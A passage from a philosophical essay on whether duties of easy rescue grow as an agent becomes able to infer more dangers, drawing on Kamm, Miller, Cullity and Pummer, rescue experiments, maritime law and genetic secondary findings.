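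In the radio case, the driver is not near the danger and cannot see it, yet she still seems to have a duty to help. But she hears a call for help, so the case shows that hearing about a danger can be enough, which is less than premise 3 requires. A closer test would leave out the call. Suppose the driver passes a cyclist riding up a dead-end mountain road, then stops at a café at the bottom. An hour later, the cyclist has not come back down, and a lorry driver on the radio complains about a freshly broken barrier on one of the bends. Nobody has mentioned an injured person or asked for help. If the driver in the café is as sure that someone is lying hurt below the road as she was when she heard the call, she seems just as bound to go up, or at least to call an ambulance.

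Some readers may feel less sure about the cyclist than about the man on the radio. This may be partly because it is hard to imagine being so confident on such evidence, even when the example stipulates it. People who read that an inference is 95 per cent certain may still treat it as a guess, in which case they are reacting to doubts about its reliability rather than to the fact that it is an inference.

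### Kamm's argument that distance matters

The American philosopher Frances Kamm gives the best-known defence of a moral difference between near and distant victims. She designs pairs of cases that are alike in everything except the factor under test. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, quotes two of these cases from her book *Intricate Ethics*. In Near Alone, a visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond where many children are drowning. She can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that triggers rescue equipment. In Far Alone, the children are drowning in a distant part of the country, and she can save one by putting $500 into the same kind of machine.

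These cases improve on the usual comparison between a drowning child and a charity appeal because in both, the visitor would pay the same amount, would be equally certain to succeed, and is the only person who can help, and the children are foreigners to her. Kamm thinks that we still feel a stronger obligation in Near Alone, and that nearness explains the feeling. She considered whether *salience*, meaning how forcefully a need strikes the person who might meet it, might explain it instead. She answered that the difference remains when the need is salient in both cases.

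Even so, the visitor says "I alone see" the children in the first case and "I alone know" about them in the second. Kamm's two cases therefore differ in how the visitor knows about the children as well as in distance, which matters for premise 3. If people do feel more obliged in Near Alone, either difference could be the reason.

Kamm also held that a pattern in our intuitions justifies nothing until we can explain why the factor behind it should matter. Her tentative explanation starts from people's freedom to give their own interests and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. Someone who uses that freedom lives from her own position in the world, and may thereby acquire a duty to look after what is associated with her, such as her belongings and the area around her. This reason depends only on location, so it covers the child behind the reeds, who is a few steps from the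 walker even though the walker only infers that the child is there. Even if Kamm is right, then, inferring a danger rather than seeing it does not in itself weaken the duty.

Kamm's earlier essay, *The new problem of distance in morality* (2004), further weakens the connection with eyesight. She rejects the usual assumption that the relevant distance must lie between the helper and the person in need, because a helper can also be near to or far from other things. Her examples include people with arms long enough to reach across India. A more practical example is someone on holiday abroad who can use a remote control to start her boat, which is moored beside a drowning swimmer. If the boat's distance from the swimmer is what matters, it makes no difference whether she learns of the swimmer from a camera, a phone call or inference.

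### Closeness, encounter and being the only one who can help

The political philosopher David Miller gives a fuller account of why closeness matters in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. He thinks that the victim has a right to be rescued and that others may enforce it. If a strong swimmer is idly watching someone drown, a bystander who cannot swim may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea to make him help. Miller thinks we usually have only a reason, not a duty, to help distant people in need. He agrees with Singer that distance has no moral significance in itself, so he looks for features of a rescue that normally accompany closeness and could turn a reason into a duty, and he identifies three.

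The first possible ground for the duty is that the victim is *uniquely vulnerable* to one person's decision. A rescuer must notice the danger and act quickly, which normally requires being close, so the person on the spot is often the only one who can help. But inference can also put an agent in that position. Everyone on a beach may see a swimmer in trouble, whereas only the information company has put together the records that point to carbon monoxide in one house. The resident depends on the company because nobody can see the danger. If unique vulnerability grounds the duty, inferred dangers will often meet that condition better than visible ones.

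Miller comes close to accepting this when he discusses a drone operator who spots someone in peril through a remote camera. If no other drone is in the area, the victim depends on the operator alone, though he may be many miles away. Miller thinks we would then have to revise our idea of closeness or loosen its connection with the duty, and that if such cases became common, "perhaps" we would interpret the duty more broadly. Although Miller defends closeness, he thus allows that new technology could extend the duty. But the operator still sees the victim, so the case does not settle what he would owe if his software had inferred the danger from a stopped heart monitor.

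Miller's second feature is a *personal encounter*. The rescuer recognises another person in desperate need, the victim recognises someone who could help, and they may exchange looks or words. Turning away after that seems appalling. As Miller notes, the British philosopher Fiona Woollard treats physical proximity and personal encounter as separate grounds of the duty in her book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), whereas he uses encounter to help explain why proximity matters.

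Encounter is more closely tied than unique vulnerability to how the rescuer knows of the victim, since people usually meet by seeing or hearing each other, and nobody meets a stranger by deducing that he exists. But a rescuer can see a victim without encountering him. A man who finds someone unconscious at the roadside has no exchange with him, and he still has to help. An encounter can also happen when the danger itself has to be inferred. The resident who asked the company about her headaches encountered it, in a limited sense, by asking for help with what turned out to be a symptom of the danger. The company already knew of her and had to infer only the danger. The same is true of the woman who asked for a translation of her husband's threat.

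A view like Woollard's would therefore treat some inferred dangers differently from others. It could recognise a duty towards someone who has approached the agent, and another towards the child behind the reeds, who is physically close. It would give much less support to a duty towards someone whose danger is discovered when a program compares old records overnight, because that person is neither near nor in contact with the agent. Such a person might still have a claim on some other ground, since even if proximity and encounter are each enough for a duty, something else might be too. Miller doubts that contact over the internet has the same moral significance as meeting face to face, but he leaves room for exceptional cases in which vulnerability or encounter at a distance is enough.

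Miller's third feature is *personal space*. We claim some control over the area around our bodies, and can object if someone stands too close. In return, Miller thinks, we should accept some responsibility for what happens there. But people may have to rescue a swimmer a hundred yards away, far outside anyone's personal space. Miller answers that the space can stretch according to what is happening in it. If a stalker follows a woman at a distance, she can reasonably demand that he stay out of the much larger area in which she can see him. This connects the duty to the range of sight only loosely, since the walker at the reeds cannot see the child even though the child is well within the space around him.

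We can test these grounds by comparing a danger that is inferred but near with one that is seen but far. If a ground depended on how the agent knows of the danger, it would be missing in the first case and present in the second.

| Proposed ground | Child behind the reeds, inferred | Person in peril, seen by drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness of the helper | Present | Absent |
| Only one person able to help | Present | Present |
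| Personal encounter | Absent | Absent, unless the victim can signal to the operator |
| Salience of the need | Weak | Strong |

Only salience follows the pattern, and it is the hardest of the four to defend as a moral ground. Unger thought that how conspicuous a need is explains much of our reaction to nearby victims but has no moral weight. In Hartford's summary of his point, a life should not be less worth saving because the person's distress is less wrenching to see.

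Miller's further reason for limiting the duty to people close by is that the limit leaves us largely free to live our own lives, since few of us are ever near someone who needs rescuing. Rejecting premise 3 and limiting the duty to visible dangers would leave a human being similarly free, but an agent with a million cameras would still see a great many people in trouble. The limit would therefore stop the duties from growing with inference power but not with sensing power. Whether the duties become too much to ask depends on the number of rescues, so that question arises for visible dangers too.

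### What people judge in experiments

Singer and Kamm both argue from the psychological claim that people judge near and far cases differently because of the distance. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested this claim in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013). Their second experiment varied whether the victim was near or far and whether the person in the story saw the victim directly or by video on a phone. They analysed answers from 849 people, who rated on a six-point scale how strongly that person was obliged to help.

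| How the person learns of the need | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sight | 4.78 | 4.70 |
| Phone video | 4.33 | 4.45 |

Direct sight raised the sense of obligation by 0.35 points, averaged over the two distances. Distance had no effect, with the overall average only 0.02 points higher for far victims than for near ones. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* quotes the psychologists' conclusion about Kamm's own pair of cases, which is that people may feel slightly more obliged in Near Alone because the suffering reaches the agent more directly, not because the victim is near.

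This result is a mild problem for the expansion argument, because how the agent learned of the danger was the factor that made a difference, roughly as an opponent of premise 3 would predict. But the effect was small, and people who read about the video still gave ratings well into the upper half of the scale. More importantly, the experiment did not test premise 3, because it compared two ways of seeing. Someone who watches on a phone as a child drowns sees the child less directly than a witness on the bank, but infers no more than the witness does.

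A direct test would describe the same child in the same pond and vary only the agent's evidence. The agent would see the child in one version, hear of the danger from a reliable friend by phone in another, and infer it from boots and a floating net in a third. Participants would also need to report how sure they thought the agent was, since otherwise a lower rating of the duty to rescue in the third version might only reflect the agent's perceived doubt.

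Nagel and Waldmann studied distance again in *On having very long arms* (2016), varying the location of the means of helping while the person in the story stayed far from the victims. Participants saw a stronger obligation when the means were near the victims, which is the kind of distance that Kamm's 2004 essay allows for. In further experiments, they traced the effect partly to the assumption that nearby means would work better and partly to a sense that the agent was more personally involved. An agent that can act through equipment all over the world might therefore strike people as more obliged than one that can only send money, but this would be because of its power to act, not because of how it knows about the danger.

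Newer evidence makes the finding about distance less secure. In *Does Distance Matter?*, Marshall and Wilks (2024) asked 406 adults and children in the United States whether one stranger would "have to" help another if help was needed and possible. The two strangers lived either within walking distance of each other or a flight apart. Adults were more likely to say yes when the strangers lived near each other. The estimated probability of a yes was 5 per cent for near strangers and 0.9 per cent for far ones in the first study, and 15 and 4 per cent in the second. Children of about six made no clear distinction, so the researchers think that people learn fairly late in childhood to deny obligations to distant strangers.

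These results do not flatly contradict the earlier ones. Marshall and Wilks left the need unspecified, which may be why so few adults thought that anyone had to help, and a vague request for help is very different from a child drowning. They told participants that people can help distant strangers, for instance by giving money, but acknowledge that participants may still have thought it easier to help someone nearby. They also did not vary how the helper learned of the need. An earlier study by Baron and Miller, which they describe, has a similar limitation. Baron and Miller asked students in the United States and India about donating bone marrow, and both groups felt less responsible for a stranger on the other side of the world than for one in the same town. Neither stranger was in view, so sight cannot explain the difference, but someone from the same town is also socially closer.

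### Whether the difference concerns blame

Perhaps both sides are partly right, because people's reactions combine two separate judgements. Hartford distinguishes whether an act is wrong from how much blame the agent deserves. She draws on *quality of will* theories, which hold that blame depends on how much concern for others the agent's conduct shows. In her view, physical distance between strangers can greatly affect blame even if it doesn't affect whether an act is wrong. Stepping over a starving person on one's doorstep shows more indifference than deleting a charity's email.

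Hartford writes about distance, but her distinction also applies to inference. Someone who watches a child start to drown and walks on must be more callous than most people. Someone who reads a line in a report, understands that it means a stranger will probably die, and moves on to the next line may just not have felt how serious it was. Both may do equal wrong while the second deserves less blame. If so, premise 3 is true of duties, and the feeling that inferred dangers matter less is about blame.

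This explanation also has limits. Participants in Nagel and Waldmann's experiment rated obligation rather than blame, though people may well mix the two judgements when they answer. Inference also doesn't always make a failure more forgivable. A witness at a pond may freeze in panic. A sailor who calmly calculates where the second dinghy will be by midnight and then goes to bed has no such excuse, because her reasoning shows that she paid attention to the danger and did not care.

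### Laws that require presence, and the rule at sea

The common law imposes no general duty to rescue, as Weinrib explained, but a few American states have created one by statute, with different triggers. Minnesota and Rhode Island both limit the duty to a person "at the scene of an emergency" who knows that someone else faces or has suffered grave physical harm. Vermont's 1967 law does not require the person to be at the scene. It applies to anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm, if they can help without danger to themselves and others are not already helping.

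None of these laws specifies how a person must have come to know of the danger. Minnesota's wording covers the walker who infers that a child is behind the reeds, because he is at the scene and knows. It would not cover someone watching a live video of the same pond from another town, even though he sees more than the walker does. Vermont's wording could cover both. The states therefore differ on location, the factor that Kamm and Miller discuss, and not on whether the danger is seen or inferred.

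There are practical reasons for a law to require presence. A prosecutor can often prove that someone stood beside a pond and watched, but it is much harder to prove what a person at home had worked out. Miller's idea that bystanders may enforce the duty faces the same difficulty, because they can see the swimmer on the beach looking on but cannot see that somebody has drawn a conclusion. These are reasons for caution in enforcing a duty, and they apply less to organisations whose computers record every warning they produce.

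The duty to rescue at sea also once depended on finding the victim. The 1910 Brussels convention on salvage required a ship's master to assist everybody "found at sea in danger of being lost", if he could do so without serious danger to his own ship and the people aboard. For most of seafaring history, a master had hardly any way to learn that a distant ship was in trouble except by coming across it. Radio was already changing that, and the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 showed how much difference it made.

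The *Carpathia* was 58 miles from the *Titanic*, too far away to see it, when its radio operator picked up the distress call. Its captain turned round at once, and the ship rescued about 700 people. The *Californian* was less than twenty miles away by its captain's estimate, but its only radio operator had switched off for the night. Its officers saw white rockets and did not conclude that a ship was sinking. A British inquiry later found that the *Californian* might have saved many of those who died. The *Carpathia*'s crew learned of the danger only by radio, yet they understood it better than the officers who saw the rockets.

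The first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) followed in 1914. It required a ship's master who received a distress call from another vessel to go to the aid of the people aboard, and it required some classes of ship to keep a continuous radio watch. The First World War prevented the convention from coming into force as planned, but later versions kept the duty to respond. In the expansion argument's terms, the duty to respond is a knowledge-triggered duty, while the radio watch is a limited duty to search, since its purpose is to find out whether anyone needs help. The diplomats had to add the duty to keep watch expressly because it did not follow from the duty to respond or from the invention of radio.

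The trigger has since widened. The 1974 version of SOLAS originally bound a master who received "a signal from any source" that a ship, an aircraft or its survival craft was in distress. Amendments adopted in 2004 replaced "a signal" with "information", and the rule now binds a master who receives "information from any source that persons are in distress at sea". The master must then proceed at full speed if the ship is in a position to help. If he thinks it unreasonable or unnecessary to go, he must record his reasons in the ship's log.

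The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) keeps both the older and the newer trigger for the duty to rescue. States must require masters to assist anyone they find in danger of being lost, and to go to the rescue of people in distress if informed of their need. Only the second requirement is limited to action that "may reasonably be expected" of the master. Distance explains this limit more simply than a legal preference for people the master can see. People he finds are already near the ship, whereas a message may concern someone several days' sailing away.

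"Information from any source" plainly includes reports, but a court could read the rule as either including or excluding a master's own deductions. A master who receives a message that a yacht is sinking has information that people are in distress, whereas one who notices that the yacht has missed two radio calls and that a gale has crossed its route has information from which he might infer that they are.

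The law deals with inference more openly for the organisations that coordinate rescues. Under the International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue of 1979, a coordination centre may open a case simply because a vessel is overdue or has failed to make an expected report. The case becomes more serious as further attempts to make contact fail, and the centre eventually treats the vessel as being in distress if the unsuccessful inquiries suggest that it probably is. Nobody needs to have seen the vessel or received a call from it. The centre reasons much as the sailor does about the second dinghy. When it alerts nearby ships, their masters receive its inference as information, which binds them under SOLAS.

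A coordination centre has these duties because states set it up to do this work, so its duties do not prove that a private person who draws the same conclusion has them too. The sea is also unusual because help is scarce and every crew may need it one day. But maritime law shows that inference can trigger a workable duty of rescue, and it gives some support to the idea that duties can grow automatically. Diplomats had to decide to extend the master's duty beyond the people he found, but once the rule covered signals from any source, satellite beacons and mobile phones could give him more occasions to act without a further change to the rule.

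## How many rescues can be owed when an agent knows of very many dangers

A ship's master can usually answer one distress call, but with only one ship he could not answer a hundred in an hour. Premise 4 of the expansion argument is that the other conditions of easy rescue (serious danger, ability to help, little sacrifice) still hold as the known cases multiply. If an agent knows of very many dangers, each of which would be easy to avert if it were the only one, the number it must avert depends partly on how much it has to give up in total, and partly on what other people are doing and how its help affects them.

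### How a limited budget caps the number of rescues

Suppose an agent knows of *k* dangers a day, each rescue takes *c* minutes, and morality requires the agent to give up at most *B* minutes a day. The agent then owes at most *k* or *B*/*c* rescues a day, whichever is smaller. The table uses a limit of 60 minutes a day.

| Known dangers a day | Time per rescue | Most rescues owed a day |
|---|---|---|
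| 10 | 1 minute | 10 |
| 50 | 1 minute | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 60 |
| 10,000 | 1 minute | 60 |
| 10,000 | 6 seconds | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 seconds | 10,000 |

When the agent goes from knowing of 10 dangers to knowing of 50, it has five times as many duties to rescue, as the expansion argument implies. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds no rescues because the agent already knew of more people than it had time to help, so learning of 9,000 others only changes whom it chooses to rescue.

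That choice can still matter a great deal. Suppose one danger in a hundred threatens a family of four, and the rest threaten one person each. If an agent can make 60 rescues and knows of 1,000 dangers, about ten of them will threaten families, and it will save about 90 people by rescuing those families first. If it knows of 10,000 dangers, about a hundred will threaten families, and it can save 240 people with the same 60 rescues.

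Philosophers disagree about whether the agent must put the families first. Discussing his book *The Rules of Rescue* in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), Theron Pummer says that it is sometimes wrong to save fewer people rather than more, even when it would be permissible to save nobody. If so, more knowledge can make the agent's duty more exacting without increasing the number of rescues owed. Muñoz objects in a review that the book offers no new argument for counting numbers in this way.

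Choosing also takes time. If the agent needs half a second to read each report, 10,000 reports will take 83 minutes, which is more than the hour it has. It would do better to read some of them and start helping.

In the last two rows of the table, a more capable agent can help faster. If it can send a warning in six seconds, it can owe 600 rescues a day, and if each warning takes about a third of a second, it can owe all 10,000. This growth comes from greater power to help, since the agent knew of the same 10,000 dangers when it owed only 60 rescues. Better inference can be part of that power. If a one-minute rescue consists of 40 seconds working out whom to phone and a 20-second call, an agent that saw the answer at once could make 180 calls in its hour. Better inference alone could not raise that number further, because each call would still last 20 seconds.

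### Whether the costs of separate rescues add up

The model assumes a limit on the agent's total sacrifice, whereas the duty of easy rescue, as usually stated, limits only the sacrifice required for each rescue. Rulli and Millum distinguish the duty's *force*, meaning how much sacrifice it can require, from its *scope*, meaning how many cases it covers. Their worry about cheap antimalarial drugs, which researchers could give to one patient after another, is about scope. Limiting each rescue to a minute would not help with this worry, because someone awake for 16 hours a day could spend all that time making 960 one-minute rescues.

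The philosopher Garrett Cullity compares two approaches to this problem in *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, which Brand-Ballard explains in a review of the book. The *iterative* approach treats each new person in danger as though she were the first, while the *aggregative* approach also counts the sacrifices already made in earlier rescues. The iterative approach leads to what Cullity calls the Extreme Demand, which requires an affluent person to go on giving until there are no more lives to save, or until the next contribution would by itself be too great a sacrifice.

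Cullity thinks there is a good case for the iterative approach. The tenth person needs help as much as the first did, and the rescuer's help for the other nine does nothing for him. Cullity (2009) also argues in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* that people cannot escape the Extreme Demand just by giving extra weight to their own interests. Even if a woman counted a minute of her own life as worth a thousand minutes of a stranger's, the stranger's remaining years would outweigh that minute in each new rescue.

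His own reply starts from the reasons for saving a life. We ought to save a drowning man partly because of what he will go on to enjoy, such as his friendships and the projects he cares about. But a person's interest in something can't be a good reason for requiring others to help him get it if it would be wrong for him to have it. So if the drowning man's interest in friendship helps explain why we must save him, it must be permissible for him to spend time on his friends, and for his rescuer to do the same. The Extreme Demand would forbid this to both of them, and so would undermine one of the reasons for rescuing anybody.

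Cullity concludes that we should take the aggregative approach. On this view, a person may stop helping when her total sacrifice becomes substantial enough that others could be morally required to help her avoid it, but she must still do a good deal before then. In his book chapter *Requirement* (2004), he defends some kinds of personal spending but thinks that the comparison with saving a life still counts against other kinds.

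Brand-Ballard is not persuaded. He imagines a man who drops a bag of diamonds into a river. The man owns a few of them and stole the rest, and a passer-by can retrieve the whole bag or nothing. Perhaps she should leave it there, but the man's interest in his own diamonds still gives her *some* reason to help. Similarly, the drowning man's friendships could give us a reason to save him even if he ought to have spent more of his time on charity. Letting him drown would not make anyone more generous, so nothing outweighs that reason. This criticism of the argument's main step seems right to me, but it does not show that the Extreme Demand is true.

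Pummer defends a limit on the total in a different way. According to *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), people may pursue their own plans only because considerations of personal sacrifice and autonomy permit it. In *When can you refuse to rescue?*, an essay for Oxford University Press, he imagines someone who can save a distant stranger once an hour by pressing a button, losing a little money or time each time. Refusing on any one occasion would seem wrong, but Pummer doubts that she must press it every hour for the rest of her life.

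Pummer explains this by separating the reasons for helping from the permission to refuse. The reason to save each stranger stays equally strong, but the permission to refuse grows stronger as her sacrifices add up, until it excuses her from making even a small one. Sacrifices she reasonably expects to make later also count, so she can help early in life, late in life or a little at a time. He suggests that many people must give at least 10 per cent of their lifetime resources. If they gave only time, that would be 96 minutes of a 16-hour day, compared with the hour in the model.

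Pummer (2023) argues in *Frequent Rescues* that having frequent chances to help makes no moral difference in itself, although the sacrifices that go with it can. On this view, an agent that knows of 10,000 dangers, but has never helped anyone and does not expect to, has no more right to refuse to help than someone who passes a single child drowning in a pond.

The size of the limit remains vague. Pummer thinks that people must give up an hour to save a life but need not give up a decade, and he doesn't claim to know where the line falls. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *The Rules of Rescue* argues that readers need a deeper account of permissions not to help to judge when they outweigh the reasons to help. Pummer also raises a harder case, in which someone who has already given a great deal to charity comes across a drowning stranger. Most people think that she must save the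 stranger, though she could refuse another charity. If they are right, some rescues fall outside the limit.

### Whether an agent with no life of its own has a limit

Cullity and Pummer both set limits that protect the rescuer's own life. Pummer says in the Blog of the APA interview that if people could give away half their resources without losing any well-being or autonomy, they would have no significant permission to keep them. An artificial agent with no well-being and no plans of its own would lose nothing by making another rescue, however many it had already made. Cullity's argument would not excuse it from further rescues either, because it would have no friendships or personal projects to protect.

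It doesn't follow that the agent must spend all its time on rescues, because other people have claims on what it does. (If such an agent cannot have duties at all, the duties belong to the people who run it, along with whatever limits apply to them.)

An agent's users have a claim on the resources it might use for rescues. Rulli and Millum argue that fairness, rather than self-interest, limits an institution's duty to rescue, because whatever it spends on one person is no longer available to the others it serves. They discuss Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who died in 1987 after Oregon's public health insurance programme refused him a bone marrow transplant. They think the refusal might have been justified if the money could do more for the people the state served, and that his doctor might also have been justified in fighting for the treatment.

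This limit is weaker when the users' needs are slight. Suppose an AI system answers a million questions a day, and each rescue uses as much computing power as ten answers. If it makes 10,000 rescues, 100,000 questions will have to wait. Some philosophers hold that small harms to many people, such as the headaches in an example Muñoz mentions, can never add up to something worse than a death. On that view, 100,000 people waiting a little longer for a recipe have no claim that could outweigh a life, but a user who asks about a sudden pain in his chest does.

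The agent's assigned task sets a different limit. Rulli and Millum think that a heart surgeon may keep treating her patient even if the same money would save more lives through better sanitation, because her role makes her responsible for him. Similarly, a translation system could give priority to the people waiting for translations. But the surgeon still has the ordinary duty of easy rescue when she walks past someone drowning in a pond, so a task seems to affect an agent's priorities without releasing it from the duty altogether. The task can also limit what the agent is able to do, if nobody has authorized it to telephone strangers or spend money.

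Finally, somebody has to pay for the computers. If the owner is one person of modest means, Pummer's limit protects her. A large company can spread the expense so widely that nobody notices it, much as taxpayers share the cost of a fire service. Rulli and Millum suggest that an institution could likewise compensate the man who sacrifices his sports car to save a child from a train. Unlike a human being's daily hour, a limit based on the owner's resources can grow. A company that doubles its computing power may be able to make twice as many rescues without inconveniencing its users any more than before, even if it learns of no further dangers.

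### When many agents know of the same danger

The sailor above the harbour was the only person who knew about her forty boats. If ten neighbours had the same equipment and skill, a fair division would leave each with about four. Greater capability therefore adds fewer duties per agent when many agents gain it at once and share the work. Without some arrangement for dividing it, the lifeboat station might get ten calls about one dinghy, or none because each neighbour assumes that another has called.

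Miller argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that when several people could help, the duty belongs at first to the group. Its members must coordinate, and each then has a duty to do a fair share. They might draw straws or act together, as when two people each take an oar and a third pushes off the boat. The neighbours could coordinate by keeping a shared list of the boats already reported.

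Some rescuers may not do their share. Miller imagines five rescuers and five people in danger, where each rescuer ought to save one person but four of them walk away. He compares the remaining rescuer to Charles, who together with Ben borrows and damages Mary's car. If Ben refuses to pay his half of the repair, Charles does not then owe Mary the whole amount. In Miller's view, the remaining rescuer likewise owes only one rescue as a matter of justice. She has a strong reason to save the other four if she can do so without excessive sacrifice, and may have a *humanitarian* duty to, but nobody may force her to save them, and they cannot say that she wronged them if she doesn't. In *Taking up the slack?*, Miller (2013) raises the same problem about countries that cut their fishing while others ignore their quotas.

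Many philosophers think he lets the remaining rescuer off too lightly. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case in which ten children need rescuing from a pond and nine of the ten adults there leave. The last adult seems to have the same duty as if a fallen tree had blocked the others' way. They point out that we do not usually refuse to help victims because a wrongdoer is responsible for their plight. They also criticise the philosopher Liam Murphy's view that everyone's share is fixed at one moment and never revised. If one adult reaches the pond at 10.05 and another twenty seconds later, there is no good reason to fix the shares at either moment.

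Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees with Miller that the extra work is unfair but blames the people who caused it. If someone leaves a child for another swimmer to save, they wrong both the child and the swimmer, who must take up at least some of the slack. Finley's main real example is the rescue of migrants in the Mediterranean. After more than 300 people died when a migrant boat sank off Lampedusa in 2013, Italy's navy began a search and rescue programme credited with saving some 200,000 people in about a year. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. The operation that replaced the programme was criticised for concentrating on border control.

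The dispute matters less when rescues require very little of the rescuer. If the sailor's nine neighbours do nothing, the 36 extra calls will take her less than two hours over the summer. Finley would say that she must make them, and Miller that she has at least a strong reason to. They would still disagree about whether anyone could force her and whether the crews could complain if she refused.

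A very capable agent may also make other people less willing to help. The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that if conscientious people have a duty to take up the slack, others will be tempted to leave the work to them. Finley replies that "expect" has two meanings. We can *predict* that the sailor will call and still *require* her neighbours to do their share, so her reliability does not release them. This answers the moral worry, but Finley does not say whether people will in fact hold back.

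### Burdens on other people

The usual conditions of easy rescue include the rescuer's sacrifice but leave out burdens on other people. Muñoz shows that a burden on the rescuer can make a rescue optional, while a burden on someone else can make it wrong. If a man could save a stranger's life only by losing his own legs, he may refuse, though it would be admirable to go ahead. If he could do it only by crushing the legs of an unwilling third person, it would be wrong.

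Many rescues take little effort from the rescuer because other people do most of the work. The sailor's call takes three minutes, but the lifeboat may be at sea for two hours. One lifeboat could make at most twelve such trips in a day, even if its crew never rested, so it could not reach a hundred dinghies that day even if all of them were reported. If half the reports were false alarms, six of the twelve trips would be wasted while people in real danger waited.

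Cullity points out that small restrictions on a person's freedom could together become intolerable, even if each is reasonable because it spares someone else a much greater restriction. Losses of privacy seem to build up in a similar way. A man with a dark sense of humour might not mind if a company checked on him once after a joke about death, but he would have good reason to object if it did so every week.

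People in danger may also not want to be rescued. According to Cullity, one of the things we owe one another as people who make our own decisions is the right to decline help we need. A woman rowing alone across an ocean may know the risks and have accepted them. An agent that infers her danger from a weather map and her last known position still doesn't know whether she wants to be rescued.

Others may come to depend on help that nobody promised them. Miller notes that the usual story of the drowning child has no other children nearby who might jump into the pond because they expect a rescue. Suppose that crews in the sailor's harbour used to report 35 of their 40 emergencies each summer. She now reports all 40, a gain of five each summer, but the crews grow careless and would report only 20 on their own. If she goes away for a summer without telling them, 20 emergencies will go unreported.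 That is 15 more than before she arrived, which cancels the gain from three summers of watching.

She never agreed to keep watch, so it would be unfair to require her to stay at the harbour every summer. But if she knows that the crews rely on her, she should at least tell them when she is leaving. An agent that watches over millions of people might have to say publicly what it does and does not look for, so that they don't give up precautions they still need.

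### Why a duty to warn can remain

These burdens often count against taking control of a situation but not against giving a warning. Suppose the information company thinks a house may contain carbon monoxide. It could telephone the resident or send someone to break down the door. Let a needless call count as one unit of harm, a forced entry as 500 and a death as 10,000. If breaking in were the only option and always worked, it would do more good than harm when the chance of gas was above 5 per cent.

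But the company can telephone first. If nine in ten residents would answer and get out, breaking in as well would help only the tenth, so it would be worth the harm only if the chance of gas was above 50 per cent. The call would be worth making even if the chance was only about 1 in 9,000. At 10 per cent, the company ought to telephone rather than break in, although breaking in would have been justified if nobody could call. If the resident does not answer, the calculation changes again, because she may already be unconscious.

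A warning also lets people decide for themselves. The ocean rower can hear about the storm and carry on. A warning that explains how to recognise the danger next time encourages dependence less than other kinds of rescue do. Because warning someone requires so little sacrifice from the agent, a limit on total sacrifice allows more warnings than any other kind of rescue.

Warnings can also impose burdens, particularly when the danger comes from another person. Rulli and Millum note that psychiatrists have a duty to warn people whom a patient threatens, and that clinicians must sometimes tell relatives about an infection or a genetic risk. This duty can override a patient's right to confidentiality, and in the United States a doctor who breaches confidentiality may face legal penalties. So a loss of privacy does not always outweigh a duty to warn, even when it would be a good reason not to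 take a more drastic step.

Warnings can also become too numerous to be useful. If a resident receives twenty a week and nearly all are false, she will probably stop reading them, including the true one about her furnace. Some people cannot safely receive a warning. If the translation service warned the woman whose husband had bought a gun, and he regularly read her messages, the warning could put her in greater danger than saying nothing.

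## Institutions whose ability to detect danger has grown

Several kinds of institution have become much better at detecting danger over the past twenty years, often while trying to do something else. Geneticists sequence whole genomes, universities predict which students will fail, American intelligence agencies learn of planned killings, and the European Union's border agency watches the Mediterranean from the air. If duties to rescue grow automatically, these institutions came to owe more help as their instruments improved, even if no one changed the rules. Their history only partly tests this claim, because it shows which duties people accepted, and people can be wrong about what they owe.

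### Genetic findings that nobody asked for

Older genetic tests examined one gene or a handful, so a laboratory looking for the cause of a kidney disease learned nothing about the patient's heart. Modern sequencing can read nearly all of a person's roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes at once, which gives the laboratory data on many diseases that neither the patient nor the doctor asked about. But Koplin and colleagues point out that finding a danger in those data takes a lot of extra analysis.

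The usual research policy is to disclose findings that researchers come across, but not to search for them. In lecture slides, the bioethicist Benjamin Berkman (2022) calls this the "stumble strategy". He and a colleague, Gliwa, questioned it in a 2013 paper, arguing that researchers may acquire a duty to search once the medical benefits increase and searching becomes less burdensome, provided that participants are unlikely to get the information elsewhere, such as from their doctors or a consumer testing company.

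On this account, better technology strengthens the case for a duty to search by making searches easier and their results more useful. But it also weakens that case by making tests cheap enough for people to buy themselves, since researchers owe less to someone who can easily find out without them.

Gliwa and Berkman base the duty on the extra care that researchers owe their participants. Koplin and colleagues prefer to base it on the duty of easy rescue, which more people accept. They cite a survey of 796 members of American research ethics committees, in which something like the duty of easy rescue was the most common reason for returning findings. They also adapt the limit on sacrifice to institutions, suggesting that a research institution can reasonably bear a burden if it does not seriously jeopardise its main purpose, such as producing medical knowledge.

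In other slides, Berkman predicts that sequencing will make the distinction between incidental and intended findings less meaningful. A radiologist may notice a shadow while looking at something else, but sequencing software reports only on the genes it is set to examine, so a laboratory has to decide in advance how much to look for beyond the test's original purpose.

In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, a professional body, made that decision for patients. It recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome also analyse 56 genes linked to diseases for which there is some intervention, according to Relias Media's *Controversy over incidental findings in genetic testing*. The College called the results incidental findings but defined them as "the results of a deliberate search", as quoted in Illumina's *Incidental (secondary) findings*. It has since adopted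 the term "secondary findings".

The recommendation was controversial. *No Choice For You* (Wright and Middleton, 2013) gives the example of a two-year-old whose doctors sequence her genes to explain an intellectual disability. Under the recommendation, the laboratory would also check her and her parents for variants linked to cancer and heart disease, because the College thought it unethical not to look. The College later allowed patients to opt out.

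The list grew to 78 genes by 2022 and to 84 in 2025. *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025) describes how genes are added. Anyone may nominate a gene, a working group of specialists votes, and the College's board approves the result. In the latest round, the group added three genes, rejected three and postponed a decision on one.

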